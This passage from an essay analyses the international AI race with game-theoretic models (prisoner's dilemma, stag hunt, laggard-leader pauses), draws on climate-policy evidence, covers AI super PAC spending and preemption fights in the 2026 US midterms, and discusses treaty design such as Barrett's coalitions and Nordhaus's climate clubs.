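At this point racing still looks like the safer choice. It does as well as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3), and better if the rival races (1 against 0). The stag hunt appears only in the last column, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of joint restraint because they expect cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, to reduce the risks. That assumes cooperation would work, which Aschenbrenner doubts.

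They could have reached a stag hunt more directly by lowering the payoff for racing alone, since a country racing alone would run many of the same risks as two countries racing together. Cutting that payoff from the original 4 to 2 would produce a stag hunt without any assumption about the benefits of cooperation. They also say that only the order of the figures matters, so their tables cannot show how much confidence either side would need in the other.

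### Slowing down without stopping

A country can show restraint by developing AGI more slowly, without giving it up. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI, and that each chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The first to develop it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of a badly made AGI.

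A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, for an average gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, it can be an equilibrium for both countries to accelerate or for neither to, as in a stag hunt.

If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, two countries that both keep to the baseline each get 7, the average of 10 and 4. If one accelerates alone, it gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, minus c, and the other gets 5.8, minus c. The gain from accelerating alone is therefore 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, before subtracting c.

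| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep to the baseline** | 7 | 7 |
| **Accelerate alone** | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| **Both accelerate** | 6 | 5 |
| **Keep to the baseline alone** | 4.8 | 3.8 |

With c at 1, a country gains by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 6 instead of 7. With c at 2, accelerating while the other holds back leaves a country 0.8 worse off, so joint restraint is stable, but each country still has to be at least 60 per cent sure that the other will hold back. A smaller prize would also help. If the winner shared enough of the benefits to raise B from 4 to 7, the gain from accelerating, before c is subtracted, would fall to 0.6, and restraint would be stable even with c at 1.

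In the many-round version of the model, let r be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In a round without AGI, each country earns C from ordinary AI if both keep to the baseline, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, joint restraint is stable when (1 − r) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] is less than r × (C − F).

Suppose c is 1, the value that gave a prisoner's dilemma in the one-round game, but a country earns 0.1 more per round at the baseline than by accelerating. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.09, so restraint is stable. If the chance is 50 per cent, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.05, so restraint is no longer stable.

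A slower developer may not earn more in the meantime, though. A faster one might have accidents that turn the public against it, but it would also have better products to sell. If accelerating earns 0.5 more per round, restraint fails when the chance of arrival is 10 per cent, even if c is 2. A more distant AGI then makes restraint harder, because the countries have longer to collect the extra income.

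The threat of lasting retaliation can make up for this, as in the simpler repeated game. Restraint can then last if AGI is far enough off and both sides do better by holding back together than by accelerating together.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard does not

The discussion so far has assumed that both countries are equally capable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to be ahead. Dung co-wrote the paper, as did two people who work for the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely.

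In the model, each country either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A country that pauses keeps developing AI, safely but more slowly, so it can still win. A safe win is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and more if the loser shares in the benefits.

The paper finds four cases, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far ahead the leading country is. In "Safe Harmony" both countries pause, and in "Preemption" both race. "Trust" is a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to pause if the other will too, but races if it expects the other to race. In "Subversion" the leading country pauses and the one behind races.

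In the paper's formulas, whether two equally capable countries race depends on their confidence in each other over a wide range of possible harms from a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low, both race when the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and each will pause only if it is confident enough that the other will too. Above 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the lower limit falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because extra speed then adds less to a country's chance of winning.

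Now suppose one country has a lead that would give it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both made the same choice, and that a catastrophe costs 2. The formulas give these payoffs, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Whatever the other does, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, which outweighs the 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins.

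Trust cannot solve this, because the laggard races even if it is certain that the leader will pause. Two equally capable countries facing the same cost would be in a stag hunt and could agree to pause, so in this example the lead removes the basis for an agreement. That complicates the proposals by Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, which rely on a wide American lead. But a wide enough lead also makes the laggard's choice matter less. If the gap in the example were two and a half times as large, the laggard would still race but would have only a 3 per cent chance of winning.

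Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a stable pause more likely. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. Most of this evidence shows growing concern, but not how any government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival, and much of it predates the Trump administration's AI plan, "Winning the Race".

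### If the rival is already racing

Even in a stag hunt, racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what. They consider that situation unrealistic, because no country is bound to race and each can influence the other.

In the blog post and the RAND model, joint racing remains an equilibrium partly because one racer creates all the risk and a second adds none. If a second racer increased the risk, joint racing might no longer be an equilibrium. In the RAND example, accelerating would stop being the best reply to an accelerating rival if it added more than 1.2 to the shared cost.

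Grace gives an example in which a country should work only on safety even though its rival works only on speed. In the example, unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is a little less wise, and would spoil 5 per cent of the good outcomes if it won. By working only on safety, the country gives up an even chance of winning, but half of the safety benefit carries over to the rival's system. On these figures, about 16 per cent of outcomes are bad or mediocre if both countries race, and about 12 per cent if one of them works on safety.

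The example depends on the rival using the safety research and on defeat being fairly harmless. A government that expected the winner to dominate it would not easily accept either assumption. Grace offers the example only as evidence that the best choice is less obvious than it seems.

Grace also doubts that countries always need to solve a game like this before they hold back. Hardly any country allows humans to be cloned or genetically modified, and a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Grace thinks these technologies could make a country more competitive, yet knows of no explicit international agreement to avoid them. If leaders came to believe that superintelligence would probably kill them, they might avoid it in the same way. But superintelligence might also give one country military control over the others, which was never a prospect with cloning.

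### Whose estimate of the risk counts

In these models, both sides agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose that country A puts the risk at 20 per cent and country B at 5 per cent, and that both consider a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. A would pause if B did. But B expects to do better by racing whatever A does, and A knows this, so A races too. The more optimistic country decides the outcome, and with more than two capable countries, a single optimistic one would be enough to make the others race.

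Doubt about the other side's estimate can be enough to cause a race. Suppose both countries privately put the risk at 20 per cent, but each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other puts it at 5 per cent and will therefore race. Neither can be more than 40 per cent sure that the other will pause, and each needs to be at least 44 per cent sure before it will pause itself. So both race, even though both would have preferred to pause and either would have done so if it had known what the other believed.

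Abraham and colleagues say that the United States and China would need to share information and verify each other's commitments, so that each knows the other sees the danger. Uncertainty about the danger itself is another obstacle, since players in laboratory games cooperate much less well when they do not know what threshold triggers a shared disaster.

Published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity vary widely. Grace reported in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put it at 5 to 10 per cent. Among company heads, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put it at 10 per cent or more, according to the blog post. Sam Altman has called the risk "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible".

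The post concludes that the company heads' own views imply cooperation with China should be possible. That follows only if they also think a catastrophe would be many times worse than winning would be good. If the threshold is 10 per cent, some of their estimates fall right on it and others are too vague to compare with it. None comes from a head of government. The post mentions that Xi Jinping has spoken of "loss of control" risks, but describes this as hard to interpret.

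### What winning is worth

A reader of the blog post objected that the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of a catastrophe. Someone who expects superintelligence to open up the resources of the universe might set W equal to D, which puts the threshold at 50 per cent. If W is four times D, the threshold is 80 per cent. The reader also suggested that people who think superintelligence could cure ageing may fear that they will die if it is delayed. Grace reports hearing this motive too.

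Nobody has measured W or D, and which game the model produces depends largely on the values chosen for them. Ratios that a serious person might defend give almost any result between 1 and 80 per cent. The argument shows that an AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, but it cannot show that the actual race is a stag hunt.

The people who decide may also have different payoffs from the countries they act for. Grace wrote in Time that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but could matter a great deal to researchers and investors hoping for fame and fortune. Their W includes the rewards of winning, while most of D falls on everyone else. Roussel and colleagues make a similar point about governments. An American president's party faces an election every four years, and what helps it win may not be best for the country in the long run.

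## Third view: the obstacle lies in domestic politics

Models of the AI race usually treat each country as a single player, although governments answer to people who disagree with one another. Most models of climate diplomacy do the same, and the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger think this has misled scholars about why climate policy fails. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they argue that climate policy depends mainly on distributive conflict, the struggle inside each country between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose. A carbon tax, for example, costs coal companies money and brings business to wind turbine makers. On this view, governments act when the winners are politically stronger than the losers, and other countries' behaviour matters much less.

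If this view is right, the climate record is weaker evidence about AI than Aschenbrenner supposed. When he asked how the climate treaties have gone, he assumed they went badly because countries were in a prisoner's dilemma. If oil companies and coal-state senators were the real obstacle, the record shows little about whether rival countries can trust each other, though it may be a warning about what their own industries will do.

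### Carbon taxes without a treaty

Aklin and Mildenberger took two predictions from the theory of free-riding. The first is that governments will reciprocate, doing more when others do more and less when others do less. The second is that they will do nothing without a treaty to restrain free riders.

Neither prediction fitted what they found. By 1995 five northern European countries (Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) had carbon taxes, although no treaty yet obliged anyone to cut emissions. In 2001 the United States, then the world's largest emitter, abandoned the Kyoto Protocol. If governments had been reciprocating, others would have relaxed their own efforts, but climate policies kept spreading, and the European Union started its emissions trading scheme in 2005.

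They also point to polls in which more than 60 per cent of Americans supported climate action whatever other countries did. Tingley and Tomz (2013) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for cutting emissions only if others cut theirs. They found much more support for punishing polluting countries in other ways, such as economic sanctions.

The carbon taxes are weaker evidence than they seem. The five countries that adopted them were rich and produced a small share of world emissions, so the taxes addressed little of the problem. Several of these countries also charged energy-intensive industries a lower rate, either of which theory could explain: their governments may have worried about foreign competitors, or the industries may have lobbied well. Aklin and Mildenberger accept that the two theories often predict the same behaviour, which makes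 it hard to use such cases against either.

### The Senate vote and Bush's reversal

American policy on Kyoto is the obvious example of a country refusing to act because others would not. In July 1997, a few months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any climate agreement that bound industrialised countries without also setting commitments for developing ones in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, where approval required a two-thirds vote.

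Aklin and Mildenberger explain the episode mainly by domestic politics. Senators with coal mines and heavy industry at home had reason to oppose a climate treaty whatever China did, and China's exemption gave them an argument that was hard to vote against. The resolution's text partly supports this reading, because it also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, an objection that Chinese participation would not have removed.

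But the vote was unanimous, and some of the senators wanted action on climate change. Since the argument also persuaded senators with no coal to protect, it was probably more than a cover for coal interests.

George W. Bush's reversal fits their reading better. As a candidate in 2000, Bush promised to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. In March 2001 he dropped the promise in a letter to Hagel and three other Republican senators, citing the price of electricity. He also objected in the letter that Kyoto exempted China and India. But he had already opposed Kyoto during the campaign, when the exemption was publicly known, so it can hardly explain why he changed his mind about power plants. Aklin and Mildenberger see the reversal as a victory for domestic opponents of climate policy.

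### What a free-riding model actually predicts

In *Comment*, a response in the same journal, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) object that standard models of collective action imply neither prediction. If they are right, Aklin and Mildenberger's tests cannot show whether free-riding matters.

The ten-country game described earlier shows why reciprocity does not follow. A country in that game does better by carrying on however many others hold back, so it has no reason to respond to them. In versions where each extra cut does less good than the last, a country cuts less when others cut more. Countries in these games reciprocate only under further assumptions, for example that they face each other repeatedly and punish breaches.

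Inaction does not follow either if countries can choose how much to cut emissions. Suppose each unit of cuts gives each of the ten countries a benefit of 1, and cutting x units costs a country x²/2, so each further cut costs more than the last. After x units, the next small cut costs x per unit. A country acting alone keeps cutting until that cost reaches its own benefit of 1, so it cuts 1 unit. If all ten agreed to count the benefits to everyone, each would keep cutting until the cost reached 10, so each would cut 10 units.

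Each country gets a net benefit of 9.5 in the first case and 50 in the second. So all ten adopt a climate policy without a treaty, but they still lose most of the possible benefit to free-riding.

Domestic conflict fits into the same model. Suppose lobbying leads every government to count the cost of cuts at twice its true level.

| Cuts per country | No treaty | Treaty that ends free-riding |
|---|---|---|
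| **Governments count the true cost** | 1 | 10 |
| **Lobbying doubles the cost they count** | 0.5 | 5 |

With these figures, a treaty multiplies cuts by ten, while defeating the lobby doubles them. If there were three countries and the lobby multiplied the cost by eight, the lobby would be the larger obstacle. In either case, evidence that lobbies matter is not evidence that free-riding is unimportant.

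Aklin and Mildenberger state their answer in the title of their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). They have a point about the burden of proof. The free-riding theory had shaped climate diplomacy for decades, but if it is compatible with both the presence and the absence of carbon taxes, neither outcome can confirm it.

The exchange settles that countries adopt climate policies without a treaty and without waiting for others, so free-riding does not mean that nobody will act alone. It leaves open whether they do as much as they would all prefer. Sweden's carbon tax shows that the Swedish figure is above zero, but not whether it is nearer 1 or 10.

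### Following the leader

Later work has looked for free-riding in how countries respond to each other. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, examined climate laws passed by 199 countries and the European Union between 1990 and 2024. If countries treated each other's efforts as a substitute for their own, a country should be less likely to pass a climate law after a year in which others passed many.

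Instead, countries were more likely to pass laws after others had done so. When the number of laws passed elsewhere doubled, a country's chance of passing one the following year was about 19 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of only about a third. Two indices of policy strictness, covering 40 to 50 countries, gave a similar result. When the average score of the other countries was one point higher, a country's own score the next year was 0.8 to 1 point higher.

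Melnick attributes this to learning. A government that sees others investing in clean energy concludes that the investment probably pays off, and that conclusion can outweigh the temptation to leave the work to them. In the model, some countries follow the leader and others free-ride. Melnick calls the statistics a probe of the theory's assumptions rather than proof of cause and effect. The correlation could also come from events that affected many governments at once, such as a fall in the price of solar panels.

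In *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, Houser, Larsen and Greenstone examine whether American pledges lead other countries to do less. They find that the rest of the world has pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of cuts for every tonne the United States has pledged. The rest of the world also produces most of the emissions, so its larger total does not rule out free-riding. The ratio also does not show how much other countries would have pledged if the United States had pledged nothing.

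Houskeeper's *Explaining National Variation in Climate Change Mitigation* offers evidence against this view, finding that a country's costs and benefits, taken together with its size, strongly predict its emissions. Size matters because a large country keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts. In the example above, a country that gained 3 from each unit instead of 1 would cut 3 units without any treaty. A free-riding model predicts this pattern, though large countries also differ from small ones in other ways.

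### Those who want nobody to act

A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, but some of the most active opponents of climate policy want no one to cut emissions. Colgan, Green and Hale (2020) build a theory on this difference in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*.

Colgan and colleagues divide people and companies by what they own. "Climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, lose value if the world cuts emissions. "Climate-vulnerable" assets, such as coastal property and fisheries, lose value if it does not. Skills are assets too, and climate policy can make a coal miner's skills worthless. The politics become "existential", in their term, when a group might lose everything it lives on. Such a group will fight a policy even if the country as a whole would gain from it.

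Their state-level example is Saudi Arabia, which worked to undermine a scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free rider would have welcomed a report that persuaded others to act, but Saudi Arabia sells oil, so it loses when anyone acts.

The ten-country game shows how the two positions differ. A free rider gets 9 if the nine others all hold back. Suppose one of the ten is an oil exporter that loses 2 in sales for every country that holds back. If all nine do, it gets 9 minus 18, or −9, and it would have been better off if none had. If the others threaten to stop holding back, a free rider may comply, but the exporter has no reason to, because it would gain if they carried out the threat.

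Companies behave similarly inside countries. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. One remedy is to compensate the owners who stand to lose. Parliament paid slave-owners when Britain abolished slavery, whereas in the United States bargaining failed and civil war followed. But owners who expect a better offer later have reason to refuse the current one, and governments have made only small payments so far.

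This theory gives more reason for hope over time than the free-riding theory does. Each policy changes what assets are worth, and so changes who has money and influence in the next political fight. For example, a country that builds a wind industry also gains a lobby for wind power. Delay has the opposite effect, because it leaves the opponents of climate policy richer.

### Do voters insist that others go first?

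If voters thought like the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a foreign government could win their support for climate action by promising to do more if their country did. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) tested such pledges in three experiments across ten countries with large emissions.

A country's pledge raised support for ambitious policy in other countries only if it was unconditional. Requests for money or technology from abroad gained foreign support only if the country asking also made an ambitious promise of its own. In most countries, people favoured making part of their own country's pledge conditional only if the unconditional part already reached at least the average level needed to prevent dangerous warming.

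Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges do more to build support at home than to secure better agreements abroad. That helps a government that wants to act, but one whose voters want emissions cut whatever other countries do would find it hard to carry out the threat that sustains restraint in the repeated game. However, survey respondents give up nothing by expressing support, and people who support climate action in principle may still vote against a higher fuel price.

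### Money in the American midterms

AI rules also create winners and losers, and in the United States both sides have spent heavily to influence them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors funded the first, Leading the Future, which began work in August 2025. The money was meant to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

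A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. So the AI industry is divided over regulation, unlike the fossil fuel industry in accounts of climate politics that pit it against everyone else.

The networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI regulation bill as a member of New York's state assembly. He lost in June, but told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports.

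After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, which observers attributed to public anger about data centres and jobs. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate on whom they had bet most. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

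Public First had an interest in saying so, and Republicans did badly overall that year. Still, the money did not buy what its donors wanted. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that the cryptocurrency and AI industries together spent $250 million, and that most of the money spent in races where it could have made a difference supported losing candidates. White thinks the cryptocurrency groups, whose methods the AI networks copied, get much of their power from lawmakers' fear of them, which a string of defeats reduces.

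Polls have shown for several years that most Americans would accept slower AI development. In a 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

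These majorities had not led to a federal law on frontier AI by the end of November 2026. One likely reason is that most voters only mildly prefer slowing AI, while a slowdown could threaten some companies' survival. Another is that people who dislike AI do not all want the same thing. A voter angry about a nearby data centre may want it built elsewhere, and an international limit on training would do little to meet that demand.

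### Who gets to make the rules

Much of the fight in Washington has been about whether states may regulate AI at all. Congress can override state laws, and *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Republicans were trying again to do so. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, but would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's response that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

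Rivalry with China does not explain this dispute very well. It could be a reason to oppose any strict rules, but a state law and an equally strict federal law would burden American companies about equally against Chinese ones. The choice between them matters much more to Americans who would have to comply with fifty sets of rules, or who trust their state's legislature more than Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to persist after the midterms, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

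In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for rules themselves, but their warnings met "political intransigence", according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but unlikely to do it quickly. By October, many in Washington saw AI leaders as a political liability, according to Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*.

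After a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off the September debate, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, suggested that it had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). When Amodei proposed mandatory safety rules at the end of November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He argued that the rules impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

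An audit that costs $10 million a year does weigh more heavily on a small company. It takes 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, and half the revenue of one with $20 million. How strong an objection this is to a law depends on whom the law covers. If it applied only to the few developers that train the most powerful systems, a startup adapting a small model would pay nothing. Not all safety advocates want such an exemption, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

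The charge is also weaker evidence of motive than it seems. Amodei's company might gain from rules that hurt smaller competitors, and he might still be right that the rules are needed. Under Aklin and Mildenberger's theory, a policy with some powerful winners should be easier to pass. Yet eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws.

### Is China a reason or an excuse?

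American companies and officials often say that China will race no matter what the United States does. One can test whether this is someone's real reason for opposing a limit by asking whether they would accept the limit if China did.

Sacks's objection to Amodei's plan, as VandeHei and Allen report it, fails this test because audits would cost an American startup just as much if China required them too. OpenAI cited the race against China when it opposed copyright restrictions, but that argument is also suspect, since free training data would be worth money to the company even if China had no AI. Like the clause about economic harm in the Senate's 1997 resolution, these are objections that no promise from Beijing could meet.

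Other uses of the argument are harder to dismiss. Amodei would slow down only as far as the lead over China allows, but he asks for domestic rules anyway. The stakes may also be much higher than in climate policy, if Aschenbrenner is right about what the winner of an AI race could do. A government that used China as an excuse not to cut emissions could be sincere in citing China as a reason not to limit AI.

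The argument can also be sincere and still be useful to companies that want to avoid regulation. Such a company will choose the objection most likely to persuade, and many officials do fear China. If China accepted a verifiable limit, those officials would drop their objection, but the company would still oppose regulation. It would have to argue on other grounds and might find fewer allies.

Domestic pressure can even change which game a country is playing. In the earlier two-country race, winning was worth 10 and a catastrophe −90, so a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe made the race a stag hunt. Suppose that companies and investors who expect to profit persuade their government to treat winning as worth 30. Racing against a rival that pauses then has an average payoff of 6 instead of −10. That government is now in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even if it is sure the rival will pause,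 although neither the technology nor the rival has changed.

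## Fourth view: a treaty can change the incentives

The drafters of a treaty can decide how many countries must join before it takes effect, what countries lose by staying out and what they gain by joining. On the fourth view, these choices can give countries that would otherwise race or pollute an incentive to hold back. Much of the theory comes from Scott Barrett, who first considered a treaty with none of these features and found that it would achieve little.

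### Why the fifth country stays out

In Barrett's (1998) model in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to hold back, based on what is best for them as a group. Each outsider decides separately and does not hold back, because it is always better off that way. Barrett assumes that members comply with the treaty.

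In the ten-country game, a country that holds back loses 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, 1. If only three countries joined a treaty, each would lose 3.5 and gain 3, so they would not hold back. A fourth member would raise each member's gain to 4, making the treaty worthwhile.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (they carry on) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
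| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | none left |

An outsider that joined the first four members would get 1.5 instead of 4. If five countries joined, any of them could leave and get 4 instead of 1.5, because the other four would still find the treaty worth keeping. But if one of four members left, the remaining three would give up the treaty, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. So membership stays at four, even though each country would get 6.5 if all ten joined.

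If all ten countries joined, they could not credibly threaten to abandon the treaty if one of them left. A country that believed the threat would stay, since it would get 6.5 by staying and 0 if the treaty collapsed. But if it left, the other nine would get 5.5 each by continuing and nothing by giving up, so they would continue, and the tenth country knows this.

Barrett gets the same limit when very patient countries play the game repeatedly. After a breach, the culprit is supposed to make amends by holding back for a round while the others do not, which gives each of the others a payoff of 1. With ten countries, the other nine would rather forgive the culprit at once and return to full cooperation, which gives each of them 6.5. With only four countries, full cooperation gives each just 0.5, so the other three prefer the punishment and their threat is credible.

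The number of members depends on what restraint costs. The table keeps the benefit at 1 per country and varies the cost.

| Cost of restraint | Countries that join | Gain to each if all ten joined | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 6.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 70% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 100% |

All ten countries join only when they have almost nothing to gain from the treaty. Barrett concludes that a treaty without outside penalties can keep all the world's countries as members only when the total gains from cooperation are small.

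Countries can usually choose how much to do, which gives diplomats another way to attract members. In the earlier example with adjustable cuts, each of ten countries cuts 1 unit on its own and would cut 10 under an ideal treaty. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus finds that only groups of two or three countries are stable in a similar model. Ten countries would form five pairs, and each country would cut 2 units.

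Suppose instead that all ten sign a treaty to cut 2 units each. A country that left and went back to 1 unit would gain only 0.5, and embarrassment might be enough to keep it in. If the treaty required 10 units, the country would gain 40.5 by leaving. This is one reason treaties that nearly everyone joins tend to require little more than their members would do anyway.

The number of countries that sign a treaty is therefore a poor measure of its success. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds ordinary trade to a model in which at most three countries would otherwise sign. Trade can make the coalition much larger, but a larger coalition does not necessarily cut total emissions by more.

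### Making it costly to stay out

Now suppose that each member restricts trade with outsiders, which costs an outsider 0.5 per member and costs the members nothing.

| Members so far | Stay out, no trade measures | Stay out, with trade measures | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

With four members, an outsider still does better by staying out. Once there are more than five, joining is better, and each new member makes staying out worse for the rest. If all ten join, nobody faces the penalty.

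The difficulty is getting past five members, because the early ones accept the losses from restraint without knowing whether others will follow. A minimum participation clause solves this by bringing the treaty into effect only when six countries have ratified it. A country then risks nothing by ratifying early, and once the sixth has ratified, the other four have reason to join. The clause would be much less effective without trade measures. If the treaty then required all ten countries to ratify, it would depend on nine of them refusing to go ahead without the tenth, even though going ahead would give them 5.5 each.

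Members can also pay reluctant countries to join. With four members, a fifth country would lose 2.5 by joining but add 1 to each existing member's payoff. If each of the four paid it 0.7, all five would be better off. But then one of the original four could leave and get a payoff of 4 as an outsider while the others kept the treaty going.

Payments also give members something to fight over. In Nordhaus's example, three regions share a surplus of 300 equally, and any two can outvote the third. Two of them could agree to take 110 each and leave the third 80. The third could then offer one of them more than 110, and so on. Payments make more sense when countries really differ, for instance when rich countries want a limit and poor ones cannot afford it.

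Another approach is to negotiate one industry at a time. Shortly after the UN climate conference of December 2023, Barrett and his co-authors proposed an aluminium treaty in Project Syndicate. Its members would switch to a cleaner production method and import aluminium only from each other. Aluminium accounts for about 2 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, so the world would need many such treaties.

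A treaty on oil pollution from ships shows how the method can work. It lets countries close their ports to tankers that do not meet its technical standards. A shipowner who wants to use those ports has to comply, and more than 99 per cent of oil now travels in ships that do. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined.

### Nordhaus's climate club

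Nordhaus applied the idea to carbon emissions as a whole. Members of his "climate club" would keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level, through a tax or tradable permits. They would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever the goods' carbon content.

Nordhaus expected members to carry out this punishment because they would benefit from it. A large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. He calculated what the United States would gain or lose each year if other rich countries had formed a club with a carbon price of $25 per ton.

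| Billions of dollars a year | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tariff** | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| **4% tariff** | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the difference comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain by putting tariffs on the countries still outside. That gain would shrink as more countries joined, but being left out would then cost more. If the United States were the only outsider, even a 2 per cent tariff would cost it about $10 billion, more than the $8.2 billion it would gain by free-riding.

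Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Some of the results were:

| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if all join | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 18% | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 18% | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 18% | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 36% | 2% | about 3 |
| $50 | 36% | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 72% | 9% | about 4 |

The approximate figures in the table are averages, because membership kept shifting in those cases. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. When Nordhaus started the simulation with a coalition of the countries that had binding Kyoto targets, but no tariff, the coalition always fell apart.

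High carbon prices are harder to sustain because the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the price. Raising the price from $25 to $100 quadruples it but multiplies the cost of joining by about sixteen, while the harm from the tariff does not increase. The club can therefore support deeper cuts than a treaty without penalties, but it also loses members when it requires cuts that are too deep.

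### When outsiders hit back

These results depend on Nordhaus's large assumption that countries amend trade law before the club starts, so that members may impose the tariffs and outsiders may not retaliate. He also warns that his plan could endanger an open trading system that took decades to negotiate.

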